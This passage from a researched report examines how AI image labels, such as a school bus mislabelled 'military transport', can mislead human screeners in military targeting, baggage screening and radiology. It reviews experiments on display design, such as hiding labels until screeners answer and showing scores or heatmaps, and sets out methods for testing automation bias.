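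The AI's role is unclear from that admission. It could have drawn a box around a building, ranked the building on a list or helped plan the attack. If the military keeps no record of the software's output for each strike, its own investigators can't find out whether a person accepted a wrong label, misread a correct one or never saw one.

More is public about the 2019 strike in Syria that followed Maven's detection of a vehicle near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance, according to Shabibi, was trained on the Islamic State leader's compound about 300 metres away, so without Maven's detection the vehicle might have driven past. If there was an error, it came when somebody decided that the men inside were a threat. The public record doesn't show what the ground commander, who called in the attack, saw on the screen, or whether anyone tried to establish who the men were. After an investigation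 by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

### The readings aboard USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Investigators had much better evidence in this case because the ship's computers had recorded their own data. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite it as the reverse of automation bias, saying the crew rejected a correct identification of the plane as civilian. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports part of that account.

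The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and gave the crew their position, speed and altitude. The crew could also read aircraft transponder codes. The recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a code of the type that civilian aircraft use. But a crew member reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. According to the inquiry, his equipment was probably still set to the area around Bandar Abbas airport, which military and civilian aircraft shared, and had picked up another plane's signal.

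Others on board then treated the aircraft as an F-14. As it came closer, crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the system's data showed it climbing. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data to fit an expected attack may have played a major role.

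The crew had correct readings that pointed to a civilian aircraft, but a person misidentified the plane, and that seems to have affected how others understood its movements. Aegis did not label the plane an airliner, so the crew had no such label to reject. The civilian code was not proof either, since military aircraft can send codes of that type. The inquiry doesn't suggest that the crew disregarded the readings because they distrusted computers, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion.

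The error was harder to catch because the large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so he depended on what crew members read out from their own consoles. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the inquiry's report and proposed studying whether those screens could show if an aircraft was ascending or descending.

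## Which displays and working orders reduce misidentification?

Designers of labelled images decide how precisely the software names an object, what appears beside the name, and when the screener sees this information. Having screeners answer before they see the label is one of the better-supported options, though part of the benefit disappears once they see it. The evidence for most of the other options is indirect, and much of it comes from medicine, where people also use software to help them search images for rare things.

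### A box without a name

The simplest change to the school bus frame is to keep the box and delete "military transport 0.62". The box still helps the analyst find the vehicle (level 1 of situation awareness), which may be most of the work in a wide aerial image, but the display no longer supplies an interpretation of it (level 2).

A box can still influence the analyst after its name is deleted. If the software boxes only the vehicles it classifies as military, the analyst will soon learn that a box means "military." In Matzen and colleagues' experiments, the blue boxes had no words on them, and people still accepted many of the wrong ones.

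*Who Goes First?* (2022) suggests that simply marking a finding can make radiologists much more likely to report it. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of animals for 33 possible findings. An AI scored each finding, and a red triangle appeared beside any that scored 60 per cent or more. Radiologists who saw the scores and triangles from the start reported 20 per cent of the findings that scored 55 to 59, but 48 per cent of those that scored 60 to 65. The scores were only a few points apart, so the triangle probably caused most of the difference.

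A more neutral design draws the same grey box around every vehicle, whatever its class, so the lorry behind the bus gets one too. However, the boxes could clutter the view of a busy road, and the false icons in Monfort and colleagues' experiment made people miss more real tanks. A vehicle that the software fails to detect would also be easier to overlook if everything around it had a box.

### Coarser names and lists of candidates

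The software can also show a less specific name when the score is low. The three-class classifier described earlier gave the bus 8 per cent for "car", 37 for "truck" and 55 for "military transport". If the designer groups the last two classes, the software can add their shares and show "large vehicle, 92%" instead of "military transport, 55%". The broader name is correct for the bus, even though this classifier has no class for buses.

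A group's share is never lower than that of any class in it, so coarser labels are right at least as often as finer ones. But they are less useful, because if the vehicle really is an army lorry, the analyst loses a correct hint about the one distinction that matters. The choice of groups also matters. If a designer grouped military transports with tanks, the label for the bus would be "military vehicle", which is coarser but just as wrong.

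Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB describe a use for coarse labels in a scenario about guarding a military camp. An airborne camera covers several square kilometres, and objects in its images are so small that software can classify them only roughly, by size and movement. The software reports a fast-moving vehicle and a group of people. It identifies the people with high confidence, but gives "playing" and "running" similar scores, and even "digging" is possible. The officer points two close-up cameras at both locations and finds children playing at one and armed people on a truck at the other. The coarse labels do no harm here because the officer has better cameras and enough time to use them.

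The software could also keep its specific names and show more than one, such as "military transport 55%, truck 37%", so that the analyst sees the second candidate. Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, tested a display of this kind with 30 optometrists from Moorfields Eye Hospital, who used retinal scans to choose one of ten diagnoses for each case. They diagnosed ten cases without AI and another ten with a bar chart of the probabilities that an AI gave to the possible diagnoses. They agreed with the reference diagnosis, which an ophthalmologist had made after examining the patient, in 81 per cent of responses without AI and 75 per cent with the chart.

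The researchers chose difficult cases. In 60 per cent of them, the AI either disagreed with the reference standard or gave a high probability to more than one diagnosis, which happens far less often in normal use. The optometrists gave 90 responses to cases in which the AI's diagnosis was wrong by the reference standard. In 58 of these, they chose the same wrong diagnosis as the AI, even though a chart showed them the alternatives.

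It is less clear that the chart caused their errors. The researchers gave each display a different set of ten cases, matched for diagnosis and difficulty, so nobody saw the same eye with and without the AI. The drop from 81 to 75 per cent was also no longer statistically significant when they left out three cases of one condition.

### Leaving the object unclassified

If no label scores high enough, the software can leave the object unlabeled. In a periscope scenario described by Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB, two vessels are labeled "civilian" and the third has only a red box and a warning. The display shows the scores for "military" and "civilian", along with a reminder that mistaking a military vessel for a civilian one could endanger the submarine, while the opposite mistake could kill civilians.

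To show that such a display is feasible, the white paper gives a classifier's results for a photograph of a whaling ship. The two highest scores were 28 per cent for "training ship", which the paper treats as a rather civilian class, and 20 per cent for "patrol boat", a military one. A display that always prints the top class would have shown "training ship" and, only by luck, correctly suggested a civilian vessel.

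A simple rule would withhold the name whenever the top score is below a threshold such as 0.70. The school bus, which scored 0.62 for "military transport" and 0.30 for "bus", would then appear without a name. The rule takes up screeners' time, because they have to identify each object the software leaves unnamed. If a third of all vessels produced a warning, as in the scenario, officers might start clicking the warnings away.

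This rule also can't catch errors with high scores. The whaling ship's scores happened to be low, but Alcorn's classifier gave a school bus at odd angles scores above 0.9 for "garbage truck" and "punching bag". A red box may also be the wrong mark for an unclassified object, because people associate red with threats. The scenario is hypothetical, so it can't show how officers would respond to the warning or the colour.

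### What a score adds

Showing the software's score along with its label might help screeners decide how much weight to give the label. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of faces in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. Their 75 participants saw the software's decision, "match" or "mismatch", and for half of the pairs also saw a percentage for how similar the faces were. They were right 1.13 percentage points more often when they saw the similarity percentage.

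All of that gain came from pairs on which the software was right. When it was wrong, participants did slightly worse with the percentage than without it, though this could be due to chance. Showing the percentage seems to have made people rely on the software more overall, without helping them recognise its errors.

The percentage measured how similar the network found the two faces, not how often such decisions were right. The network called a pair a match if the similarity was at least 60 per cent, so a participant who saw "match" and "61%" could easily have thought that the software was barely better than a coin toss. A calibrated score would give the probability that the decision was right, which is what people take the percentage to mean, and it might work better.

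In another of their experiments, Kokje and colleagues told 94 people that one AI was right 95 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, and that the accuracy of a third was unknown. All the predictions actually came from the same software, which was right about 93 per cent of the time. The three descriptions made no clear difference to how well people did. When the software was wrong, participants were less accurate than they had been with no AI.

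Calibrated scores are still useful because thresholds and formulas for combining judgements depend on them. But they are accurate only on average, so they give screeners little protection against any particular wrong label.

### Showing the reasons for a label

A heatmap colours the parts of a picture that most affected a label's score. One method makes the heatmap by repeatedly hiding random parts of the picture and recording how the score changes. For the whaling ship, the heatmap highlighted the harpoon for the military class and the rigging for the civilian class. In the scenario, the officer zooms in on the highlighted harpoon and concludes that the ship is a fishing boat.

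A heatmap of the frame showing the bus would be most useful if it highlighted something irrelevant, such as the dirt track, because the analyst could then discount the label. If it highlighted the heavy wheels, it would draw the analyst's attention to the feature that makes the bus look military and away from the row of windows.

Something similar may happen to radiologists. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which heatmaps on breast X-rays improved diagnoses only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps encouraged radiologists to find disease that wasn't there, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

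The optometrists also diagnosed ten cases with both the bar chart and coloured overlays that marked features such as fluid on the scans. They reported trusting the AI more with the overlays, but their agreement with the reference diagnosis fell from 75 to 68 per cent. They gave 20 fewer correct responses out of 300, and two cases accounted for 16 of those 20.

In one case, the AI's diagnosis was "normal", but the overlay marked small traces of a membrane on the retina, and seven optometrists diagnosed a membrane. In the other, the overlay marked possible pockets of fluid, and eleven optometrists diagnosed the wet form of macular degeneration, although the AI's diagnosis and the reference diagnosis were both the dry form. The people who trained the overlay software had marked every trace of such features, even those a doctor would consider harmless.

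Carmichael and colleagues accept that a specialist could defend the other diagnosis in both cases, so some of these "errors" may be disagreements about how much membrane or fluid counts as disease. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that overlays change diagnoses and increase trust than that they make diagnoses worse. A military display could have the same problem if one program outlined a "possible weapon mount" on the roof of the bus while another classified the whole vehicle as civilian.

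Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make an AI more acceptable without making people's decisions more accurate. This may be because the explanations increased unwarranted trust in the AI in some experiments and were too complex for people to process properly in others. Making explanations very simple isn't a reliable remedy, because in one experiment the simplest ones misled people most.

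The review covers many kinds of work, with 11 experiments in healthcare and only 5 in national security, and researchers measured reliance in several ways. Some researchers found no automation bias and thought people mainly followed advice that fitted what they already believed. If so, a heatmap could give an analyst who already suspects the bus another reason to suspect it. It seems safer to show an explanation only when the analyst asks for one, after they have looked at the whole vehicle.

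### Dates and sources for old labels

A label that comes from a database should appear with a note of who or what classified the object, when, and from which image. The map could show "military transport (software, one drone image, 14 March, not reviewed)" instead of a plain military symbol. This takes up little space and gives the next analyst a reason to check whether the vehicle is still in military use.

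At Minab, for example, showing the image's date beside the classification might have prompted a reviewer to ask for a newer image, although some reviewers may have known how old it was and continued anyway.

An agency could also set labels to expire. A vehicle's label might last an hour and a building's a few months, after which the display would show "needs checking". Staff would then have to recheck expired labels, and if thousands expired in the week before a campaign, they might renew them without looking, which would make the database look more current than it was.

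### Labels before, during or after the screener's judgement

An AI label can change how screeners handle an image before they open it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a national breast-screening programme in which radiologists could see in their list of cases which X-rays the AI had labelled normal. Some read all the "normal" ones together in the viewer with AI support, then switched to different software for the rest. They did this because doubtful cases were easier to discuss with colleagues who were using the same viewer. If an agency sorts drone frames by label, its analysts may skim the ones marked "civilian" in a batch.

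When the AI's marks are visible while people read the image, inexperienced readers seem most at risk. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. Where the AI had marked something harmless, the least experienced readers rated 63 per cent of scans as unremarkable without the marks but only 23 per cent with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 60 to 47 per cent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

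Experience doesn't always protect people this well. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti summarise, radiologists rated breast X-rays while seeing a category suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from about 80 per cent to 20 among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 among the most experienced. These drops are much larger than the effects of wrong labels on aircraft and faces, which suggests that an agency shouldn't assume the effects on its own screeners will be as small.

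Marks may not help even when they do no obvious harm. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, radiologists were about equally consistent with and without an AI, although trainees using it gave higher overall ratings for the likelihood of cancer.

The alternative is to hide the AI's output until the person has answered. *Who Goes First?* compared the two orders. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, while eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could then revise it. Those who saw the AI's output at once reported 71 per cent of the findings it had flagged, against 65 per cent for those who answered first. Answering first didn't make the work take longer.

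Radiologists' overall accuracy was almost the same whether they saw the AI's output at once (91 per cent) or answered first (90 per cent). The reason is clearer in the findings where the researchers expected radiologists to agree most.

| | Accuracy, AI shown at once | Accuracy, radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these figures, screeners who answer first are four points more accurate when the AI is wrong and two points less accurate when it is right. Answering first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right 94 per cent of the time. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the two-thirds threshold shouldn't be taken as a general rule. An agency that cares much more about the AI's rare errors than about average accuracy might still choose to have screeners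 answer first.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output also made little use of it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, and kept their first answer in about 95 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed. This protected them from its wrong flags, but they also gained little from its correct ones.

### Answers that don't survive the label

In other experiments, people gave up their first answers more readily. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A simulated AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the evidence. One group gave their judgement before seeing the rating. The other group saw the rating first, pressed a button to confirm or modify it, and then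 gave their judgement.

In the third case, 66 per cent of the people who judged before seeing the wrong rating were correct, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first. When the people who had judged first then saw the rating and had to confirm or modify it, only 43 per cent were correct. At least 17 of the 49 who had started with the right answer abandoned it. In the group that saw the rating first, 34 per cent were correct at this step, and the difference between 43 and 34 per cent could be due to chance.

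Only 10 people in the first group and 15 in the second adopted the AI's wrong rating. The choices were high, medium and low, and the AI had picked the wrong extreme, so the nearly half of each group who were neither correct nor in agreement with it must have chosen "medium". An analyst might similarly change "school bus" to "unidentified vehicle". The wrong label would have caused that error, but a test that counted only accepted labels would miss it.

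Agudo and colleagues found a similar effect of order in a second experiment with 260 people and nine clearer cases. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at an average of 28 out of 100, compared with 18 for those who hadn't. Participants judged written testimony, so the results may not predict how much a label changes someone's judgement of an image.

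People sometimes overrule software that gives its opinion first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a radiologist. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 against 85.0 per cent), because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. Sceptical readers can't fully make up for a threshold that produces too many false alarms.

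### Making people check

Some designs require people to do more than look at the label. In an experiment described by Romeo and Conti, Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs in which people had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask to see it. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a plate of food. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers with these designs than with explanations, and did about equally well with either when the AI was right. But they found the extra steps more demanding and preferred simple explanations. An agency that chose a display by asking screeners what they liked could therefore pick the less safe one.

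In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, summarised by Romeo and Conti, people relied more on their own judgement when they had longer to look before the AI's suggestion appeared, and the suggestion influenced them more when they had less time to decide afterwards. Designers may therefore gain little by adding a few seconds before the label if they take those seconds from the time for the final decision.

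In another experiment in the review, people choosing job applicants checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly when they knew it could make errors. Emphasising that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect. This is some evidence against relying on a message to screeners such as "you are responsible for this identification".

Every enforced check slows screening. If a check adds three seconds to a 15-second inspection, an officer can inspect 200 bags an hour instead of 240. To keep the queue moving, the airport would need a fifth more officers or would have to limit the check to some bags.

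### What happens when people press "confirm"

Many displays include a button to confirm the label, which is quick to use and appears to show that a person has checked the image. However, screeners who use it are judging the software's advice instead of making their own identification. Agudo and colleagues cite research on RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk of prisoners reoffending in Catalonia. Officials can confirm or modify its rating, but they disagreed with it in only 3.2 per cent of cases.

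Humr and Canan tested whether judging the advice affects trust in the software. Each participant viewed 21 annotated pictures. One group had to say whether they agreed with the AI's advice, and the other only had to acknowledge it. Both groups then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to let the AI handle such a picture in future. The researchers counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate. They also varied the time allowed for this rating from 5 to 35 seconds.

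| Time for the rating | Agreed with the AI, if asked | Would delegate, if asked first | Would delegate, if not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 71% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| 10 s | 85% | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| 15 s | 62% | 46.5% | 45.6% |
| 20 s | 68% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| 25 s | 86% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| 30 s | 83% | 62.1% | 59.4% |
| 35 s | 79% | 55.8% | 52.6% |

At six of the seven time limits, people were more willing to delegate if they had first said whether they agreed. Humr and Canan describe the gap as a violation of the law of total probability, which says that an overall rate must equal the weighted average of the rates in its parts. With 5 seconds, 71.0 per cent of those asked agreed with the AI, and 59.7 per cent of these would delegate. The other 29.0 per cent disagreed, and 13.9 per cent of them would delegate. The overall rate is therefore

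0.710 × 0.597 + 0.290 × 0.139 = 0.464

If the people in the other group silently agreed or disagreed in the same proportions, and acted on their opinions in the same way, 46.4 per cent of them should also have been willing to delegate, but only 41.2 per cent were. If the gap is real, asking the question changed what people decided next.

Humr and Canan explain this with mathematics from quantum physics. In their model, a person who hasn't answered is undecided between agreeing and disagreeing, and an extra "interference" term makes the overall rate differ from the weighted average. Answering the question removes the term. The model is one way to describe the data, not evidence of quantum processes in the brain. More ordinary explanations are also possible. For instance, people who have just said they agree with the AI may want their next answer to be consistent.

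The gaps are also small, averaging 2.6 percentage points. If the pictures were spread evenly over the time limits, each group gave about 290 ratings at each limit, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of five points. The gap nearly always went the same way, which is somewhat better evidence, but the same people gave the ratings at every time limit, so the gaps are not independent of one another.

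If the effect is real, pressing "confirm" could make an analyst more willing to leave similar pictures to the software, whether or not it was right. In this experiment, the AI was right 48 per cent of the time, yet people agreed with it about 76 per cent of the time on average. Even if they agreed with all of its correct annotations, they must also have agreed with more than half of the wrong ones. Professional screeners might do better, because the pictures were deliberately ambiguous and nothing depended on the answers.

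In a safer design, the analyst chooses a name from the full list of classes, with nothing filled in and no "confirm" button. This takes a few seconds longer but produces an identification that can be compared with the software's. Humr and Canan likewise suggest that people should decide before seeing an AI's answer.

### The bus frame, redesigned

The following design for the school bus frame combines several of these options. It is an illustration, not a tested product.

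1. The frame opens with identical grey boxes around the bus and the lorry behind it. There are no names or scores, and the analyst can turn the boxes off.
2. The analyst classifies both vehicles from the full list, entering "school bus" and "military transport". A separate field records what the bus is being used for, which the analyst leaves as "unknown". The analyst also marks each answer as low, medium or high confidence.
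3. Only then does the software's result for the bus appear. Its top score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.70, so the display shows "large vehicle, type uncertain" and lists "military transport 0.62" and "bus 0.30" underneath. A heatmap is available if the analyst asks for it.
4. The analyst can keep "school bus" or change it. The picture stays on the screen without its annotations, and the analyst has to note a visible feature to support any change. The system saves both the first answer and the final one.
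5. If the analyst is still unsure, the vehicle stays unclassified until a second reader who hasn't seen the label, or another picture, settles the matter.
6. The map shows "school bus, use unknown", with the time, the image and the analyst's name. A colleague who opens it an hour later can see how old the identification is and that nobody has established who was on board.

The fourth step is there because people in Agudo and colleagues' experiment gave up correct answers after seeing a wrong rating. Having to name a visible feature might make an analyst look at the windows again. It might also discourage them from correcting their own mistakes, so the note should take only a few words.

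An agency that films thousands of vehicles can't do all this for each one. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the software labelled about 57 as military transports. At ten seconds each, an analyst could classify those 57 without seeing their labels in under ten minutes. But if the analyst knew that only vehicles with that label reached this stage, hiding it would be pointless. Adding 57 randomly chosen vehicles with other labels would keep the analyst from inferring the label and bring the time to 19 minutes, compared with nearly three hours for all 1,000. However, the analyst would have only about a 6 per cent chance of checking each of the two real transports that the software missed.

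## How can an operator test whether a tool misleads its screeners?

An agency that wants to buy image-labeling software will probably receive a figure for its accuracy, but that figure describes only the software. To find out how the labels affect screeners, the agency has to show the same pictures with different labels to comparable people. It also has to keep checking once the tool is in use, because both the software and the screeners' habits change.

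### Better software, more misidentifications

The number of misidentifications a tool causes depends on how often the software is wrong and how often screeners accept its errors. Suppose one tool mislabels 10 of every 100 vehicles and screeners accept a fifth of the wrong labels, causing two misidentifications. A more accurate tool mislabels only 5, but screeners trust it more and accept three-fifths of its wrong labels, causing three.

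These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that reliable software makes people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, but the comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the two kinds of software also differed in how steady their accuracy was. In the experiments by Matzen and colleagues, people's overall accuracy kept rising as the boxes improved, even though they accepted more of the wrong boxes. An agency therefore can't tell from the accuracy figure alone whether an upgrade will reduce misidentifications.

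### One frame, three versions

For the main test, the agency prepares three versions of each frame. The bus is labeled "school bus" in one, "military transport" in another, and has no label in the third. No screener should see the same frame twice, because they might remember the bus. To prevent this, the agency can divide the frames into three sets and the screeners into three groups with similar experience.

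| | Frames in set A | Frames in set B | Frames in set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Correct label | Wrong label | No label |
| Group 2 | Wrong label | No label | Correct label |
| Group 3 | No label | Correct label | Wrong label |

Every frame then appears in every version, and every screener works under all three conditions, so an unusually easy set of frames or an unusually careless group of screeners can't by itself produce a difference between the labels.

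Screeners should view the frames without labels in a separate session, with the software switched off. In a session with labels, a missing label suggests that the software found nothing worth naming, so it could still influence the screener. Half of the screeners should start with the unlabeled session, so that practice and tiredness affect both sessions equally.

If wrong labels were as common as correct ones, screeners would soon stop believing the software, as many of the Australian trainees did. The agency can prevent this by mixing the test frames with ordinary ones. If a screener sees 10 test frames with wrong labels, 10 with correct labels and 280 correctly labelled ordinary frames, about 97 per cent of the labels are right. The agency should choose the number of ordinary frames to match the software's accuracy at work, and keep the time per image and the prevalence of targets at their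 usual levels.

### Finding pictures that fool the software

The wrong labels should be ones that the software really produces, since the features that cause its errors may also mislead the screener. Engineers usually find out where the software fails by looking through its errors by hand for something they have in common. In their September 2026 study, Alblas and colleagues tried to speed this up with vision-language models. Their method groups test pictures by their surroundings. A second model then describes in five words what ten pictures from each group share. If the classifier does badly on one group, the description may suggest why.

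The researchers first tried the method on 887 photographs of dogs. A classifier had named the breed correctly in 90 per cent of them. The method found nine groups, and in the worst, 14 blurred or low-resolution pictures with cluttered backgrounds, the classifier was right 71 per cent of the time. It made four errors where one or two would be normal, and with nine groups, one could easily look this bad by chance. The method also left 53 per cent of the photographs ungrouped. It did better when the researchers added artificial blur, snow, rain or black bars to the pictures, sorting all of them into three groups that largely matched the kind of damage, whether mild or severe.

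The results for military vehicles were less useful. On the Ukrainian footage, the groups mostly matched the three source videos. One group came almost entirely from the low-quality video, on which the classifier did badly, but the five-word description didn't mention the poor quality. Sorting the pictures by source video would have given the same information. Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method could speed up the search for systematic errors but isn't ready to run without people. An agency could use it to shortlist doubtful frames, then test screeners on them.

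### Which errors to count

Each result needs a comparison with the same frame shown without software.

| What to record with the software on | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels that the screener accepts | The same wrong answer without a label |
| Correct labels that the screener rejects | Wrong answers to the same frame without a label |
| Unmarked targets that the screener misses | Misses of the same targets with the software off |
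| Other wrong or vague answers, such as "unidentified vehicle" | The same answers without a label |
| Decision time | Time spent on the same frame without a label |

Suppose screeners call the bus a military transport 5 per cent of the time without a label, 15 per cent with the wrong label and 2 per cent with the correct one. The wrong label causes about ten extra errors per 100 decisions. But if the software mislabels only one bus in ten, screeners who use it will misidentify

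0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3%

of all buses, which is fewer than the 5 per cent they misidentify alone. A tool can therefore mislead its screeners and still help them. With these rates, it would do more harm than good only if it mislabelled more than about 23 per cent of buses, assuming that screeners reacted to its labels in the same way.

An average over all vehicles could hide a label's effect on particular classes, so the agency needs separate results for each pair of classes that people or software easily confuse. It also needs to count buses mistaken for military transports separately from military transports mistaken for buses, because the two errors have different consequences. But each pair needs enough decisions for a reliable result, and if the agency tests 20 pairs at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about one will show an effect by chance even if the labels have none. It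 makes sense to choose beforehand a few pairs where an error would do the most harm.

### How many decisions are enough?

A standard formula gives the approximate number of decisions, n, that the agency needs in each condition:

n = (1.96√[2p̄(1 − p̄)] + 0.84√[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)])² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the misidentification rate without a label, p₂ is the rate with the wrong label, and p̄ is the average of the two. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, or an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

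| Rise in misidentifications | Independent decisions per condition |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 25% | about 50 |
| From 5% to 15% | about 140 |
| From 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| From 5% to 8% | about 1,060 |

Many small tests, such as the Australian one with blurred clips, can therefore detect only large effects.

The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, which they aren't if the same people decide repeatedly. Ten decisions by someone who accepts nearly every wrong box, as some of Matzen and colleagues' participants did, reveal little more than one decision would. The usual correction multiplies n by

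1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If each screener sees ten wrong labels, a test for a rise from 5 to 15 per cent needs the following numbers.

| ρ | Decisions per condition | Screeners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 266 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 518 | 52 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 140 |

The correction is probably too strict for the design with three versions, because that design compares screeners partly with themselves. A pilot test would roughly estimate ρ before the agency commits staff time.

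Testing at realistic prevalence takes longer. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, 20 were military transports, and the software mislabelled about 39 civilian vehicles and left two transports unmarked. With the same mix of traffic, screeners would have to look at about 3,600 vehicles to meet 140 wrong labels, which would take ten hours in total at ten seconds per vehicle. To meet 140 unmarked transports, they would have to look at 70,000 vehicles, which would take nearly 200 hours. Most agencies will therefore have to test unmarked targets at a higher prevalence than screeners meet at work. People usually miss more targets when targets are rare, so the test will probably understate the share that screeners miss at work.

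Even if screeners reject all 300 wrong labels in a test, the true rate at which they accept wrong labels could still be about 1 per cent, because at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent trials. With 1,000 wrong labels a month, that rate would lead to about ten misidentifications a month.

### Stopping the video to ask questions

An analyst can answer correctly about the bus and still misunderstand the rest of the scene. The agency can test understanding of the whole scene with Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester stops a simulation or video at a moment the analyst can't predict, blanks the screen and asks what was happening. The tester then scores the replies against the known answers.

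For the frame with the bus, the questions might be:

- Level 1, perceiving: How many vehicles were on the road, and where were they?
- Level 2, understanding: Who were the people at the roadside, and what were they doing?
- Level 3, anticipating: What will the bus do next?

If analysts who saw the wrong label do worse than those who saw no label, the questions they get wrong show whether the label affected what they noticed, understood or expected.

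The National Academies stress that people who oversee an AI need to know how well it is performing and what information it has. The tester could therefore also ask an analyst which vehicles the software had labeled and how far to trust those labels in the current light. The tester could then ask the same questions of a colleague who works from the map, to check whether corrections reach the colleague.

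SAGAT partly tests memory, since an analyst may notice a lorry but forget it before the question comes. A question about lorries also prompts people to look for them in the next video, so the tester has to vary the questions. Frequent pauses would make little sense in baggage screening, where each image is on the screen for seconds, but the tester could ask a question after an occasional bag.

### Does preparing people for the tool help?

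Agencies usually introduce a tool with a manual or a practice session. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor et al., 2025) compared the two in a surveillance game. Each of 60 participants flew one aircraft while software flew another. Together they had to identify hostile targets, then approach them to see what weapons they had, which could damage the aircraft. Twenty participants first read a six-page description of how the software made decisions and what it was good at. Another 20 practiced one round with it, and the rest learned only how to give it commands.

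The readers and those who had practised learned sooner than the unprepared group to send the software's sturdier aircraft to do the dangerous work. But their average scores were 1,287 and 1,295, against 1,275 for the unprepared group, and these differences could easily be due to chance. On a three-question quiz about what the software would do, the readers averaged 1.85 correct answers and those who had practised averaged 1.84, compared with 1.50 for the unprepared group. These differences could also be due to chance.

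However, the readers controlled the software more directly and took fewer risks than the people who had practised. Eight readers said they had needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Those who had practised were more willing to let the software act alone, but reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a description with structured training and time to experiment.

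They also used SAGAT, with 12 pauses and 48 questions per participant, and found similar situation awareness in all the groups. The questions they describe were about the aircraft's locations and damage, so they mostly measured level 1 awareness. The pauses came every minute, so participants could have prepared for them.

The software in the game followed fixed rules and did not label images, so the study can't show whether a manual or practice would stop a screener from accepting a wrong label. It does show that people can change how they work with a tool without getting better results. An agency can test its own course by training a random half of its screeners, then giving everyone the three-version test before training the other half. For a labelling tool, the course might cover the classes the software lacks and the pairs it confuses. But the students in Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment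 got no better at detection after learning that look-alikes could fool the software, so such a course may not work.

### Fictional knives and planted labels

Screeners may behave differently once a test is over. Many airports therefore keep testing them by inserting simulated weapons into images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. Screeners who stop the bag see a message that the weapon was fictional, and those who clear it are shown what they missed. The airport learns how often each screener finds weapons during normal shifts, when the screener doesn't know which bag is a test.

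When a computer tests officers by adding pictures of fictional weapons to images of bags, the timing affects what the test measures. If the computer adds the picture after the detection aid has analysed the bag, the aid never draws a box around the fictional weapon, so the test measures only how well officers find unmarked weapons. Officers who notice the pattern may even conclude that a weapon with a box must be real. The airport can avoid this by putting boxes around some of the fictional weapons.

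An agency can test the opposite error by planting wrong labels. It takes a recorded frame of a known school bus, adds the label "military transport" and puts the frame in an analyst's queue. If 50 analysts each get one such frame a week, the agency has 300 decisions after six weeks. That is enough to usefully estimate how often its analysts accept wrong labels, although the estimate is less precise than one from 300 independent decisions because each analyst makes six of them.

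Planted errors are riskier in a live operation than in a test room. At Kenwood High School, the alarm went to several people, and cancelling it didn't stop the police. A planted alarm could have the same effect, so the system must block every message, map entry or order that depends on it until the analyst has been told it was planted. An analyst who is busy with a planted label may also miss a real target. Using recorded frames in quiet periods reduces that risk but makes the test less like the busiest hours, when screeners probably make the most errors.

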